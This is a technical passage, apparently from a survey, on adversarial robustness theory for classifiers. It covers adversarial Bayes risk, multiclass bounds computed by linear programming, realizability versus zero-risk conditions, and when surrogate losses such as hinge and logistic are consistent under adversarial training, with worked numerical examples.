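In practice we usually have a sample rather than the distribution. For a finite two-class sample, Bhagoji and colleagues compute the exact optimum from the distances between all pairs of points from opposite classes. They give a pair a score of 1 if its points are more than 2r apart and 0 otherwise, then find the assignment with the lowest total score. A later section covers the values for image data.

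A sample's adversarial Bayes risk underestimates the true one on average. For any fixed classifier, the expected robust risk on the sample equals its true robust risk. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample as any fixed classifier, so the expected optimum on the sample is at most R*_U. The sample's risk can even be zero when the true risk is not. For example, the inputs in any finite sample from the two normal distributions above are all different, so the sample's risk at r = 0 is zero, while the true risk is 0.023.

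Kim and Kwon study how this estimate varies from sample to sample. They prove a central limit theorem for the sample optimum centred on its expected value, and a second theorem, for smoothed data, centred on the population value. Both require the dual transport problem to have a unique solution, which they prove for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports. Their arguments also use the regularity of the adversary's cost function. An adversary with a hard radius does not have a regular cost function, because the cost jumps from zero to infinity at r.

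### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the least-removal formula still holds, but the conflict graph may no longer be bipartite, so its largest matching can be smaller than its smallest vertex cover. For instance, three examples from different classes that all conflict with one another form a triangle, whose largest matching has one edge and whose smallest vertex cover has two vertices. Finding a smallest vertex cover in a general graph is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for it is known.

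When the risk is not zero, it matters whether the classifier may randomise, drawing its label from a probability distribution as Kim and Kwon's classifiers do. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

With two classes, a randomised classifier can't have lower robust risk than every deterministic one. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 wherever the randomised one gives label 1 a probability above t. The average robust risk of these classifiers, with t drawn uniformly, equals that of the randomised one, so at least one of them does no worse.

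Randomising can help when there are three classes. Suppose three equally likely examples with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and r = 1.1. Every two perturbation sets overlap, but no point lies in all three, because the centre is about 1.155 from each corner. A deterministic classifier can be robustly right on at most one example, so its risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can give probability 1/2 to each of the two possible labels where two sets overlap, and probability 1 to the correct label at points in only one set. Its risk is 1/2, and no randomised classifier does better, because the probabilities of being robustly right on any two of the examples add up to at most 1.

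If r grows to 1.2, the adversary can move all three examples to the centre. The probabilities of the three labels there add up to 1, so the average probability of being right is at most 1/3. The lowest risk is then 2/3 for both kinds of classifier.

By the earlier argument, the lowest deterministic risk is at most twice the lowest randomised risk, so the condition for zero risk is the same for both. The ratio can be close to two when there are many classes. Suppose K equally likely examples with different labels are all exactly 2r apart in Euclidean distance, so that every two of their radius-r balls touch but no three share a point. The lowest deterministic risk is then 1 − 1/K and the lowest randomised risk is 1/2. With ten classes, these are 0.9 and 0.5.

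The triangle cannot arise when the adversary may change each coordinate by up to r, because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point. Randomising can still help, though. Take five equally likely points (0, 0), (9, 3), (12, 12), (3, 15) and (−3, 6), with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and r = 5. Each point conflicts only with its neighbours in the list, counting the first and last as neighbours. A deterministic classifier can be robustly right on at most two points, so its risk is at least 3/5, but a randomised one can reach 1/2.

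### Computing the multiclass risk

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, find the lowest randomised risk on finite data by linear programming. Their conflict hypergraph has a hyperedge for every set of examples from different classes whose perturbation sets share a point. Let p_v be the weight of example v, and let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives its label anywhere in its perturbation set. The lowest risk is one minus the largest value of

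Σ p_v q_v

subject to q_v ≥ 0 and to the q_v in each hyperedge adding up to at most 1.

The constraints are necessary because the probabilities of the labels in a hyperedge add up to at most 1 at the shared point. They are also sufficient. At any point z, we give each label the largest q_v among the examples with that label that the adversary can move to z. The chosen examples form a hyperedge, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and we can assign any remaining probability arbitrarily.

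The dual of this program describes the attack. In the triangle with r = 1.1, the adversary sends half of each example's probability to each of its two overlaps. Every overlap then holds two labels with probability 1/6 each, and the classifier can be right about only one of them. Its accuracy over the three overlaps is at most 3 · 1/6 = 1/2.

For three mutually conflicting examples with unequal weights, the best accuracy is the largest weight if there is a common perturbation, and the larger of that weight and 1/2 if there is not. Dai and colleagues print these values as losses, but they are accuracies. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, a common perturbation raises the lowest risk a randomised classifier can achieve from 0.5 to 0.6. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it makes no difference, because always predicting the most common label is optimal either way.

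The full program quickly becomes too large to solve. With ten classes of 100 examples each, there are about 10^20 sets that might be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore drop all hyperedges with more than m examples. Removing these constraints can only lower the computed risk, so the result is still a valid lower bound. It is the exact risk in a game where the classifier also receives a list of m labels that includes the right one. The bound can be far below the true risk. For ten equally likely examples with a common perturbation, it is 1 − 1/m, while the true risk is 0.9. On the image data they test, however, small hyperedges are enough to bring the bound close to the optimum at the usual radii, while bounds built from separate two-class problems are very loose.

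An upper bound on the risk limits how far a truncated program can underestimate it. Dai and colleagues generalise the Caro–Wei bound from graph theory. Its basic form comes from putting the examples in a random order and keeping each one that comes before everything it conflicts with. No two kept examples conflict, and an example with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), so the risk is at most one minus the average of 1/(d + 1). For the triangle this gives 2/3, the exact deterministic risk.

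### Cross-entropy and other losses

Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log q, where q is the probability given to the right label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the multiclass bounds to convex losses, including this one. It starts from an earlier formula for the 0-1 loss, in which the adversary moves each class's distribution to make the best classifier's accuracy as low as possible. The best classifier picks the most probable label at each point after the move.

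With cross-entropy, the best response to altered data is to output the true probability of each label given the altered input. The average loss is then the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the altered input is known. The adversary therefore alters the data to maximize this uncertainty. In the triangle, the lowest possible loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 when the examples conflict only in pairs and log 3 ≈ 1.10 when all three share a perturbation.

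A direct bound on cross-entropy can be sharper than one inferred from the error rate. Suppose two of four equally likely examples conflict with each other and there are no other conflicts. The adversarial Bayes risk is then 1/4. Since −log is convex, this implies that the average cross-entropy is at least −log(3/4) = 0.29. The true minimum is ½ · log 2 = 0.35, because the classifier can assign probability 1 to the correct labels of the two unaffected examples but must split its probability between the labels of the other two.

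For finite data, the extended problem is still a convex program with finitely many variables. García Trillos and García Trillos note that leaving out the larger sets of interacting classes again gives valid lower bounds. They also give an explicit formula for the optimal classifier under cross-entropy, but they assume that the classifier is measurable, which is not guaranteed when the adversary has a hard radius.

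The lowest robust cross-entropy over all measurable classifiers is zero exactly when R*_U, the lowest robust error rate, is zero. Because −log q is at least 1 − q, where q is the probability given to the right label, the cross-entropy can't be zero unless R*_U is. If R*_U is zero, a classifier that gives probability 1 to the right label throughout U(x), for almost every example x, has a robust cross-entropy of zero.

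## Why does zero risk take the place of realizability?

Many theorems in learning theory have an easy version for problems that allow a perfect classifier and a harder version for the rest. In ordinary learning theory, the easy version assumes realizability, meaning that the lowest error within the hypothesis class H is zero. Robust learning needs a different assumption, often R*_U = 0. This condition does not involve H, and it neither implies realizability nor follows from it.

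### What realizability does

Write R(H) for the infimum of R(h) over h in H. The error of a learned classifier f is then

R(f) = R* + [R(H) − R*] + [R(f) − R(H)].

Every classifier has risk at least R*, and R(H) − R* is the added risk from choosing only among classifiers in H. Only R(f) − R(H) depends on the learner. Realizability makes R(H) zero, so R* is also zero because it is never larger than R(H). Any remaining error comes from the learner, and more data or a better algorithm can reduce it.

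Realizability also makes bad hypotheses easy to spot. If some hypothesis is perfect, the learner can discard any other after one mistake. A hypothesis with error α makes no mistakes on n random examples with probability (1 − α)^n, so for α = 0.01 about 460 examples are enough to rule it out 99 per cent of the time. If the best hypothesis errs on a tenth of the data, the learner must tell an error rate of 0.10 from one of 0.11, which takes on the order of 1/α², or 10,000, examples.

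Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) show in *Realizable Learning is All You Need* that in many settings, including robust learning, a class that is learnable under realizability is also learnable without it. They run the realizable learner on every labelling that H allows for an unlabelled sample, then keep the output with the fewest errors on fresh labelled data. One of those labellings comes from the best hypothesis in H, so one of the outputs is close to that hypothesis. Without realizability, however, the guarantee is only that the error is at most R(H) + α. If R(H) is 0.3, a learner can meet this guarantee and still be wrong on three examples in ten, and the guarantee doesn't show whether the error comes from the labels or the choice of H.

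### Why it does not carry over

Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label is 1 when x is at least 1/2. If H is the class of thresholds, the data are realizable, because the threshold at 1/2 makes no errors. But an adversary who can move inputs by up to r can make this threshold misclassify every example within r of 1/2, which is a fraction 2r of the data.

For r up to 1/4, no classifier does better. As with the two intervals earlier, we can pair each class 0 input x between 1/2 − 2r and 1/2 with the class 1 input x + 2r, and every such pair conflicts. Hence R*_r = 2r, where the subscript r stands for balls of radius r. At r = 0.1, even a learner that finds the true rule exactly has a robust risk of 0.2, the lowest possible.

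To remove the unavoidable part of the robust risk, we need an assumption about the robust risk itself. With R_U(H) for the infimum of R_U(h) over h in H, the same decomposition reads

R_U(f) = R*_U + [R_U(H) − R*_U] + [R_U(f) − R_U(H)].

Assuming R*_U = 0 removes only R*_U. Also removing the extra risk from using H requires the stronger assumption R_U(H) = 0, which is robust realizability.

### Three conditions compared

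We now have three conditions on a distribution:

- Realizability in H: R(H) = 0.
- Robust realizability in H: R_U(H) = 0.
- Zero adversarial Bayes risk: R*_U = 0.

Robust realizability implies both realizability and zero adversarial Bayes risk. If x lies in U(x), the adversary may leave the input unchanged, so R(h) ≤ R_U(h) for every h. Taking infima over H gives R(H) ≤ R_U(H), and realizability follows. The adversarial Bayes risk is also zero, because the infimum of R_U over all measurable classifiers is at most its infimum over H, so R*_U ≤ R_U(H). Only the argument for realizability needs x to lie in U(x). If the adversary must replace each x by −x, a classifier that is wrong on every original input can be right on every altered one.

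One dataset shows that no other implication holds. In it, class 0 is always at 0, class 1 is always at 1, and the classes are equally common.

| Radius r | Hypothesis class H | Realizable | Robustly realizable | R*_r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | all thresholds | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | only the threshold at 0.1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.4 | constant classifiers | no | no | yes |
| 0.6 | all thresholds | yes | no | no |
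| 0.6 | constant classifiers | no | no | no |

Realizability and zero adversarial Bayes risk together do not imply robust realizability. Suppose H contains only the threshold at 0.1, and r = 0.4. The adversary can move class 0 examples up to 0.4 at most and class 1 examples down to 0.6 at least, so a threshold at 0.5 has no robust errors and R*_r is 0. The threshold at 0.1 makes no errors on unaltered data, so H is realizable, but the adversary can push every class 0 example past that threshold, so R_r(H) is 1/2.

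Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, split the robust loss in a way that explains such failures. When x lies in U(x), a hypothesis h fails on (x, y) exactly when h mislabels x or gives some point of U(x) a different label from x. They define the margin area of h as the set of points x for which U(x) contains a point that h labels differently from x. Robust realizability requires either a hypothesis whose errors and margin area both have probability zero, or a sequence of hypotheses for which both probabilities tend to zero.

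H can contain one hypothesis with no errors and another with an empty margin area, yet have no hypothesis with zero robust risk. For example, if H consists of the threshold at 0.1 and the constant classifier 0, the threshold makes no errors and the constant classifier has an empty margin area, but each has a robust risk of 1/2 at r = 0.4. Ashtiani and colleagues also construct two distributions on eight points for which H contains such a pair. Each hypothesis has the same error probability under both distributions, and the same margin probability, but the best robust hypothesis differs. This can happen because the robust risk also depends on how much the errors and the margin area overlap, which the two probabilities don't determine.

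### When no hypothesis attains the zero

A classifier with zero robust risk always exists when R*_U = 0, but it may lie outside H. Take the intervals [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2] with r = 0.1, and let H contain only the thresholds at 1.1 + 1/n for each positive integer n. The adversary can make the nth threshold misclassify class 1 examples below 1.2 + 1/n, so its robust risk is 1/(2n). The infimum over H is zero, but no hypothesis in H attains it. The threshold at 1.1 has zero robust risk but is not in H.

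Definitions of robust realizability differ. Hanneke and Shaeiri, and Montasser (2026) in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, require only the infimum of the risk to be zero. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) requires a hypothesis that is robustly correct on all the data.

The difference can make an algorithm fail. One procedure of Ashtiani and colleagues gives the learner the exact probability of every margin area. The learner discards each hypothesis that errs on the sample or has a margin area of positive probability, and returns any remaining hypothesis. With the thresholds at 1.1 + 1/n, it discards them all. Allowing margin probabilities up to α fixes the procedure and adds at most α to the robust risk.

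The problem does not arise in Ashkezari's online setting. The total robust loss over a sequence is a whole number or infinite, so if its infimum over H is zero, some hypothesis has zero total loss.

### Arguments for the substitute

Theorems about whether minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the error are usually stated for the case where H is the set of all measurable classifiers. Realizability then means R* = 0 and robust realizability means R*_U = 0, so Meunier and colleagues call distributions that satisfy the second condition ε-realisable. Awasthi and colleagues arrived at the condition R*_U = 0 from results about restricted classes. They write that zero adversarial Bayes risk "seems necessary" for the positive results then known, which assumed realizability.

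The condition requires no choice of H. Adding a layer to a network can change whether data are robustly realizable, but it doesn't change R*_U. A researcher can therefore ask whether a dataset allows a perfect robust classifier before choosing a model. The condition still depends on U, and even when it holds, a given network may not be able to represent the classifier.

Every theorem that assumes robust realizability also assumes R*_U = 0, because R*_U is at most R_U(H). *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* assumes robust realizability in a section that measures only ordinary error, so even a result about unaltered inputs can require separated classes. In Ashkezari's setting, the assumption rules out any conflict within the sequence, since every hypothesis would make at least one error on two conflicting examples. If R*_U is positive for real data,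 none of these theorems applies to that data, whatever H is.

Without an adversary, R*_U = 0 reduces to R* = 0, which is weaker than realizability. For example, if the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label is 1 only between 0.4 and 0.6, then R* is zero. But if H contains only classifiers that output 1 above a threshold, the best of them errs on a fifth of the data. The condition R*_U = 0 therefore generalises the assumption that inputs determine labels, but leaves out the assumption that H contains a good rule.

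For balls in R^d, the risk also approaches R* as the radius shrinks. Given a standard Bayes classifier, we can choose a compact subset of each of its two regions so that together they miss at most ε of the inputs. Two disjoint compact sets are a positive distance δ apart. For any r below δ/2, we can therefore give each subset's label to everything within r of it, which adds at most ε to the error, so R*_r is at most R* + ε. However, R*_r can tend to 0 with r and still be positive at every radius above 0, as it is on the uniform data with a threshold at 1/2.

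As shown earlier, zero adversarial Bayes risk also makes the accurate target and the robust target agree, but this can fail within a restricted hypothesis class. Suppose half of the data are at 0 with label 0, 40 per cent are at 1 with label 1, and 10 per cent are at 3 with label 1. With r = 0.4 the classes are separated, so R*_r is 0. Let H contain two hypotheses, one that outputs 1 from 0.1 upwards and one that outputs 1 only between 0.5 and 2.

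| Region with label 1 | Standard error | Robust risk, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 upwards | 0 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A learner that must choose from H faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although the data don't require one. Robust realizability would remove this trade-off, because when the robust risk of a sequence of hypotheses tends to zero, so does their standard error.

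### Arguments against it

Like ordinary realizability, the condition excludes noisy labels and overlapping classes, so this exclusion, the most obvious objection to the condition, is no reason to prefer the older assumption. The condition also requires that classes not be too close together, even when every label is certain.

Random label noise can raise the risk above zero without changing the best classifier, so excluding it matters less than it may seem. If R*_U = 0 and each label is then flipped independently with probability p < 1/2, a classifier that was robustly right on all the original data now fails on exactly the flipped examples, so its robust risk is p. The standard Bayes risk is also p, so no classifier does better. The weaker condition R*_U = R*, which means that the adversary causes no additional unavoidable error, still holds. Overlapping classes are a more serious problem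 because even the weaker condition can fail. For two equally common normal distributions with different means and the same variance, R*_r exceeds R* at every positive radius.

The condition can also fail at a slightly larger radius, and zero risk at one radius does not determine how much the risk rises just beyond it. Past the critical radius, the risk jumps to 1/2 for two point masses but rises gradually for the two intervals. Robust realizability has the same weakness because it also fixes U in advance. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* calls the focus on a single perturbation type a major drawback of the standard theory, since a learner cannot realistically know the right one.

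R*_U = 0 alone gives no sample size that works for every distribution. Suppose a learner is given m examples. Place 2m points one unit apart on a line, set r = 0.1, and label each point by a fair coin toss. Every labelling is separated, so R*_r is always 0. If the data are uniform on these points, the sample contains at most half of them and gives no information about the labels of the rest, so the learner's expected error, averaged over the labellings, is at least 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give it an expected error of at least 1/4, even without an adversary.

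This argument works only if the input space has room for arbitrarily many separated points, and a bounded space with a fixed radius doesn't. Consider images with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and let the adversary change each value by up to 0.1. We can divide the space into cubes of side 0.2, and if R*_r is 0, almost all the data within a cube have the same label. A learner that remembers one label per cube then has an expected standard error of at most the number of cubes divided by the number of examples. This bound is uniform, but there are 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548, which is too many for the bound to be useful. A useful bound requires another assumption, such as a hypothesis class of limited complexity.

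### Comparing with the best hypothesis in H

Agnostic learning drops the zero-risk assumption and asks only for

R_U(f) ≤ R_U(H) + α.

This benchmark makes sense for every distribution, including those with noise and overlap, but it can be very easy to meet. On the uniform data with the true threshold at 1/2, R*_r reaches 1/2 at r = 1/4. A constant classifier, which has learned nothing, then meets the guarantee for any H.

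Even agnostic algorithms may rely on the realizable case. Montasser uses an earlier reduction that first finds the largest part of the training sample on which some hypothesis in H is robustly right. It then trains on that part by boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into one, as if the data were robustly realizable. This applies the least-removal formula to a sample, except that a single member of H must fit everything that remains. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the reduction, and their bound changes smoothly from the realizable case to the agnostic one as R_U(H) rises above zero.

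### Comparing under a larger perturbation set

The formal definition of tolerant learning in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) calls the adversary's map U the actual map and the larger map V in the benchmark the reference map. The guarantee is

R_U(f) ≤ R_V(H) + α.

For balls, U usually has radius r and V has radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. The tolerantly realizable case assumes R_V(H) = 0. This implies robust realizability for U, and therefore R*_U = 0, but the converse fails. For example, with the intervals [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2], all thresholds, r = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, robust realizability holds under U. But the best robust risk at V's radius of 0.15 is 0.05, so the tolerant guarantee allows a risk of 0.05 + α even though zero risk is possible under U. If r is 0.06 instead, V's radius is 0.09 and the guarantee allows a risk of only α.

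Tolerance is justified because a user rarely has a reason to insist on one exact radius over a slightly larger one. It also permits a simple algorithm, which *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* develops. In the realizable case, the learner finds a hypothesis in H that is robustly correct on the training data under V. To label an input z, it takes a majority vote of that hypothesis over the ball of radius γr around z. If z is within r of an example x, this ball lies inside V(x). The hypothesis may be wrong in small regions of V(x) that were not detected in training, but the vote corrects these errors as long as they fill less than half of the ball around z.

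Tolerance once had the further advantage of needing far fewer examples than the known bounds for exact robustness required. Montasser's result removes that advantage by achieving the ordinary dependence on the complexity of H without any tolerance. The tolerant method is still simpler to run because it trains one hypothesis and smooths it, whereas Montasser's method takes a vote over many hypotheses. For some classes, the number of hypotheses must grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

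### Changing what counts as robust

Some authors change the perturbation sets or the loss instead of the benchmark. When the radii depend on the data, as in Chowdhury and Urner, zero risk no longer requires a gap between the classes. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) aims for the most robust classifier that is as accurate as the standard Bayes classifier. Its robustness regions also depend on the data, because a large fixed radius can make accuracy and robustness incompatible at some points. The drawback of both approaches is that the level of protection isn't chosen in advance and may be close to zero where classes nearly touch.

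Another relaxation requires the right label on most of U(x) instead of all of it. With the classes at 0 and 1 and r = 0.6, the perturbation sets [−0.6, 0.6] and [0.4, 1.6] overlap, and R*_r is 1/2. Yet a threshold at 0.5 is right on eleven twelfths of each set, so its risk under the relaxed requirement is zero. The relaxation suits random perturbations, but an adversary who can search the whole set will find the points where the threshold is wrong.

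## Do ordinary training losses work when the risk is zero?

Neural networks are trained by minimising a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, instead of the robust risk itself. A tiny change to the weights usually changes no predictions, so the number of errors doesn't show a learning algorithm how to improve, whereas the surrogate loss varies smoothly with the weights. With an adversary, a classifier can bring the usual surrogate losses as close as we like to their lowest possible value and still have a needlessly high robust risk. This can't happen when R*_U is zero and the learner may choose from all measurable functions, but it can happen with a restricted class even when R*_U is zero.

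### Adversarial training and consistency

In this section, the two labels are −1 and +1. A model assigns each input z a real-valued score f(z), and the classifier outputs +1 where the score is positive and −1 where it is negative. For an input z with label y, the product y·f(z) is called the margin, and it is positive when the classifier is right. A margin loss has the form φ(y·f(z)) for some function φ. The hinge loss uses φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), and the logistic loss uses φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), where log is the natural logarithm.

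The adversarial surrogate risk is the average of the worst loss in each perturbation set:

R_φ,U(f) = E[ sup φ(y·f(z)) over z in U(x) ].

Adversarial training minimises the sample version of this quantity. For each training example, it searches U(x) for an altered input with a high loss, then adjusts the weights with a gradient step to lower the loss at that input.

A loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution if every sequence of functions whose adversarial surrogate risk tends to its infimum also has robust risk tending to R*_U. Calibration is the same requirement, but only for distributions with a single input x, whose label is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. A loss that is consistent for every distribution must therefore be calibrated. H-consistency restricts the sequence to a hypothesis class H and compares both risks with their infima over H.

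Without an adversary, calibration is also sufficient for consistency. Meunier and colleagues recall the classical result that a continuous margin loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when it is calibrated, and that a convex loss with a derivative at 0 is calibrated exactly when that derivative is negative. The hinge and logistic losses are therefore both calibrated. The proof minimises the loss separately at each input, which is impossible when an adversary connects the inputs.

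### How convex losses fail

Put all the data at the point 0 on a line, with labels −1 and +1 equally likely, and let the adversary move inputs by up to r. A constant classifier has a robust risk of 1/2, and no classifier does better. Now take the scores

f_n(z) = −1/n at z = 0, and 1/n everywhere else.

The adversary can give an example with label +1 a negative score by leaving it at 0, and can give one with label −1 a positive score by moving it slightly. Every example fails, so the robust risk is 1 for every n. But the scores are so small that the failures cost little more than indecision. The worst loss is φ(−1/n) for both labels, which tends to φ(0). For a convex φ this is the lowest value possible, because

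½·φ(a) + ½·φ(−a) ≥ φ(0)

for every score a. With the logistic loss, the surrogate risk is 0.744 at n = 10 and 0.698 at n = 100, and the optimum is 0.693. Training therefore looks almost finished while the robust risk is twice what it should be.

Meunier and colleagues use this construction to prove that no convex margin loss is adversarially calibrated at any positive radius. More generally, they show that a continuous margin loss φ cannot be calibrated if the score a = 0 minimises ½·φ(a) + ½·φ(−a). This also rules out the nonconvex sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t), because its average over a and −a is 1/2 for every a, so a = 0 is a minimiser.

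The failure can also occur with noiseless labels and continuous scores. Take the earlier example with r = 0.6 and one class at each of the points 0 and 1, now labelled −1 and +1, where R*_U is 1/2. The scores f_n(z) = (z − 0.5)/n classify all unaltered data correctly, but the adversary can push every example across the threshold at 0.5, so the robust risk is 1. The surrogate risk is φ(−0.1/n), which again tends to φ(0), the optimum for a convex loss because the adversary can move both classes to 0.5. Ordinary realizability, which holds here for thresholds, therefore doesn't prevent the failure.

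Papers differ on how to treat a score of exactly zero. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) counts it as an error for either label. Meunier and colleagues assign it the label +1, and they object that counting it as an error for either label makes convex losses fail even without an adversary. If both labels are equally likely at one point, the score 0 minimises every convex loss, but that rule gives it an error rate of 1 instead of 1/2. This would contradict the classical consistency theorem, so they consider the rule unsuitable for studying consistency. Convex losses still fail in the two examples above when zero is assigned the label +1, because the scores ±1/n are never zero, and in the example with two points the adversary can reach scores strictly on the wrong side.

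### Why zero risk repairs them

In both examples, the adversary can make the two labels equally likely at some altered input, where a score near zero is optimal for a convex loss. This cannot happen when the adversarial Bayes risk, R*_U, is zero. Meunier and colleagues prove that if R*_U is zero for balls of some radius, every continuous margin loss that is calibrated without an adversary is adversarially consistent for that distribution and radius.

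A short two-step proof works for losses φ that never increase with the margin, have infimum 0 and satisfy φ(0) > 0.

1. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is 0. Since R*_U = 0, some classifier has zero robust risk. Give it the score t wherever it outputs +1 and −t wherever it outputs −1. For almost every example, the margin is then t throughout U(x), so the surrogate risk is φ(t), which tends to 0 as t grows.
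2. If f fails on an example (x, y), some z in U(x) has a margin of at most 0. The loss there is at least φ(0), and so is the worst loss in U(x). The average worst loss is therefore at least φ(0) times the probability of failure.

Together these give

R_U(f) ≤ R_φ,U(f) / φ(0),

where the right-hand side can be made as small as we like. Any sequence that drives the surrogate risk to its optimum also drives the robust risk to zero. Frank proves this bound for closed balls and continuous losses, using a duality theorem for the first step. The classifier from the Borel–Cantelli argument earlier makes duality unnecessary, so the bound holds for any perturbation map. How we count a score of zero doesn't matter either, since an error under any of the conventions means a margin of at most 0.

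The constant 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss and 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 for the logistic loss. For example, if the adversarial logistic risk is 0.05, the robust risk is at most 0.072. The constant for the hinge loss cannot be smaller if a score of zero counts as an error, because a model that scores 0 on the perturbation sets of a tenth of the examples and has margin 1 on the rest has surrogate and robust risks that both equal 0.1.

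The inequality in the second step still holds when R*_U is positive, but it may be useless. In the one-point example, the surrogate risk never falls below φ(0), so the bound on the robust risk is never below 1. When R*_U is zero, the optimal surrogate risk is also 0, where the bound is informative.

The proof doesn't use convexity, and it even covers some losses that are inconsistent without an adversary. For example, let φ(t) = 1 − 3t for negative t and max(0, 1 − t) otherwise. If a label is +1 with probability 0.6, the best score for this loss is 0, because the steep penalty for a wrong sign outweighs the gain from favoring the more likely label. Negative scores can therefore approach the optimum while predicting the less likely label. When the risk is zero, there are no such ambiguous inputs, and the bound holds with constant 1.

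The argument also extends to cross-entropy with any number of classes. If a classifier picks the wrong label at z, it gives the right label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss at z is at least log 2. The robust risk is therefore at most the adversarial cross-entropy divided by log 2. As shown in the earlier section on positive risk, the lowest adversarial cross-entropy is 0 when R*_U is 0.

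These bounds use the true worst loss in U(x). If a search during training misses the worst input, the average loss it finds is too low, and the bounds don't apply to it. The bounds also use the average over the whole distribution, so a low loss on the training sample alone is not enough.

### Restricted hypothesis classes

The inequality R_U(f) ≤ R_φ,U(f)/φ(0) still holds for each f in a restricted class H, so a loss of this kind is H-consistent whenever the infimum of the adversarial surrogate risk over H is zero. But robust realizability does not always make that infimum zero.

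In 2013, Phil Long and Rocco Servedio studied restricted classes for learning without an adversary. According to Awasthi and colleagues, Long and Servedio found losses that are consistent within the class of linear functions when some linear function makes no errors, even though these losses are not consistent over all measurable functions. This weaker property is called realizable H-consistency. Awasthi and colleagues look for an adversarial counterpart that assumes zero robust risk in H instead of zero error.

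They first prove that some assumption about the data is necessary. Let H consist of the linear scores w·x with w of length 1. Then no continuous margin loss is H-consistent for every distribution. If such a loss also never increases with the margin, its worst-case version isn't H-consistent for every distribution either. This contradicts a 2020 claim by Bao and colleagues about the same class.

Two simulations, which estimate the risks from ten million samples, illustrate the problem. In the first, the data are not robustly realizable. Points lie uniformly on a circle of radius 1, and r is about 0.71. Points on the right half have label +1, and points in the lower left quarter have label −1. In the upper left quarter, the label is −1 with probability 3/4. For any w, the adversary can push half of the circle across the boundary, so the robust risk is at least 0.5. A w at 45 degrees to the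 horizontal axis achieves 0.5, because the other half of the circle then lies outside the noisy quarter. Minimizing any of the four losses tested instead gives a direction at 7 or 8 degrees.

The other simulation is robustly realizable. Points labelled +1 are uniformly distributed on a vertical segment at horizontal position 0.109, from height 0 to about 0.994. The distribution for label −1 is the reflection of this one through the origin, and r = 0.1. A horizontal w has zero robust risk because every point is 0.109 from its vertical boundary, which is more than r. Minimizing most of the losses nevertheless gives a nearly vertical w.

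| Loss | Calibrated for H | Robust risk on circle (best 0.5) | Robust risk on segments (best 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | no | 0.5257 | 0.0781 |
| Logistic | no | 0.5258 | 0.0763 |
| Ramp | yes | 0.5263 | 0.0781 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 0.5261 | 0.0777 |
| Another convex loss | no | not tested | 0.0111 |
| ρ-margin, ρ > r | yes | not tested | 0 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated for H but still fail, so calibration is not enough here. Awasthi and colleagues apply these losses to the unaltered inputs, but adversarial training with the hinge loss would also fail on the segments. Since w has length 1, the adversary can lower every margin by 0.1, and no margin exceeds 1. The hinge loss is linear over that range, so minimising it means maximising the average margin. A horizontal w has an average margin of 0.109 before the attack and an adversarial hinge risk of 0.991. Tilting w to 78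 degrees raises the average margin to 0.509 and lowers the risk to 0.591, because most points move far from the boundary. But the points near height 0 move closer to the boundary, and the adversary can push them across it.

The restriction on the length of w causes this failure. If w may have any length, a horizontal w of length 112 gives every example a margin of at least 112 · 0.009 = 1.008 even after the attack. Since this is above 1, the adversarial hinge risk is zero, and the bound applies.

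The same reasoning works for any class H of continuous scores that is closed under multiplication by positive constants. Suppose the sets U(x) are closed and bounded, and some h in H has strictly positive margins throughout U(x) for almost every example. The smallest margin in each U(x) is then positive, so multiplying h by ever larger constants sends the worst loss over that set to zero. The average of these worst losses also tends to zero, because none exceeds φ(0). Robust realizability with such an h therefore gives H-consistency. The neural networks that Awasthi and colleagues analyse have bounded weights, so this argument does not cover them.

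The ρ-margin loss, φ(t) = min(1, max(0, 1 − t/ρ)), succeeds on the segments without needing longer weight vectors. It is zero once the margin reaches ρ, so a horizontal w has zero loss if ρ is between 0.1 and 0.109. Any w of length 1 with zero loss then has margins of at least ρ > r, which the adversary can't reduce to zero. The other convex loss in the table also reaches zero on unaltered data, but at 30 degrees, where some margins are below r.

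Awasthi and colleagues give a general theorem for the worst-case version of the ρ-margin loss. It assumes that H contains −f whenever it contains f, that the best robust risk in H is zero, and that some f in H minimises the ordinary ρ-margin risk over all measurable functions. As printed, these conditions are not sufficient. A counterexample uses the data from the previous section, with half of the examples at 0 (label −1), 40 per cent at 1 and 10 per cent at 3 (both label +1), and again r = 0.4. Let ρ = 1. Let f equal 1 between 0.5 and 3.2 and −1 elsewhere, and let g equal 0.01 at points above 0.5 and −0.01 at points below. H consists of f, g and their negatives.

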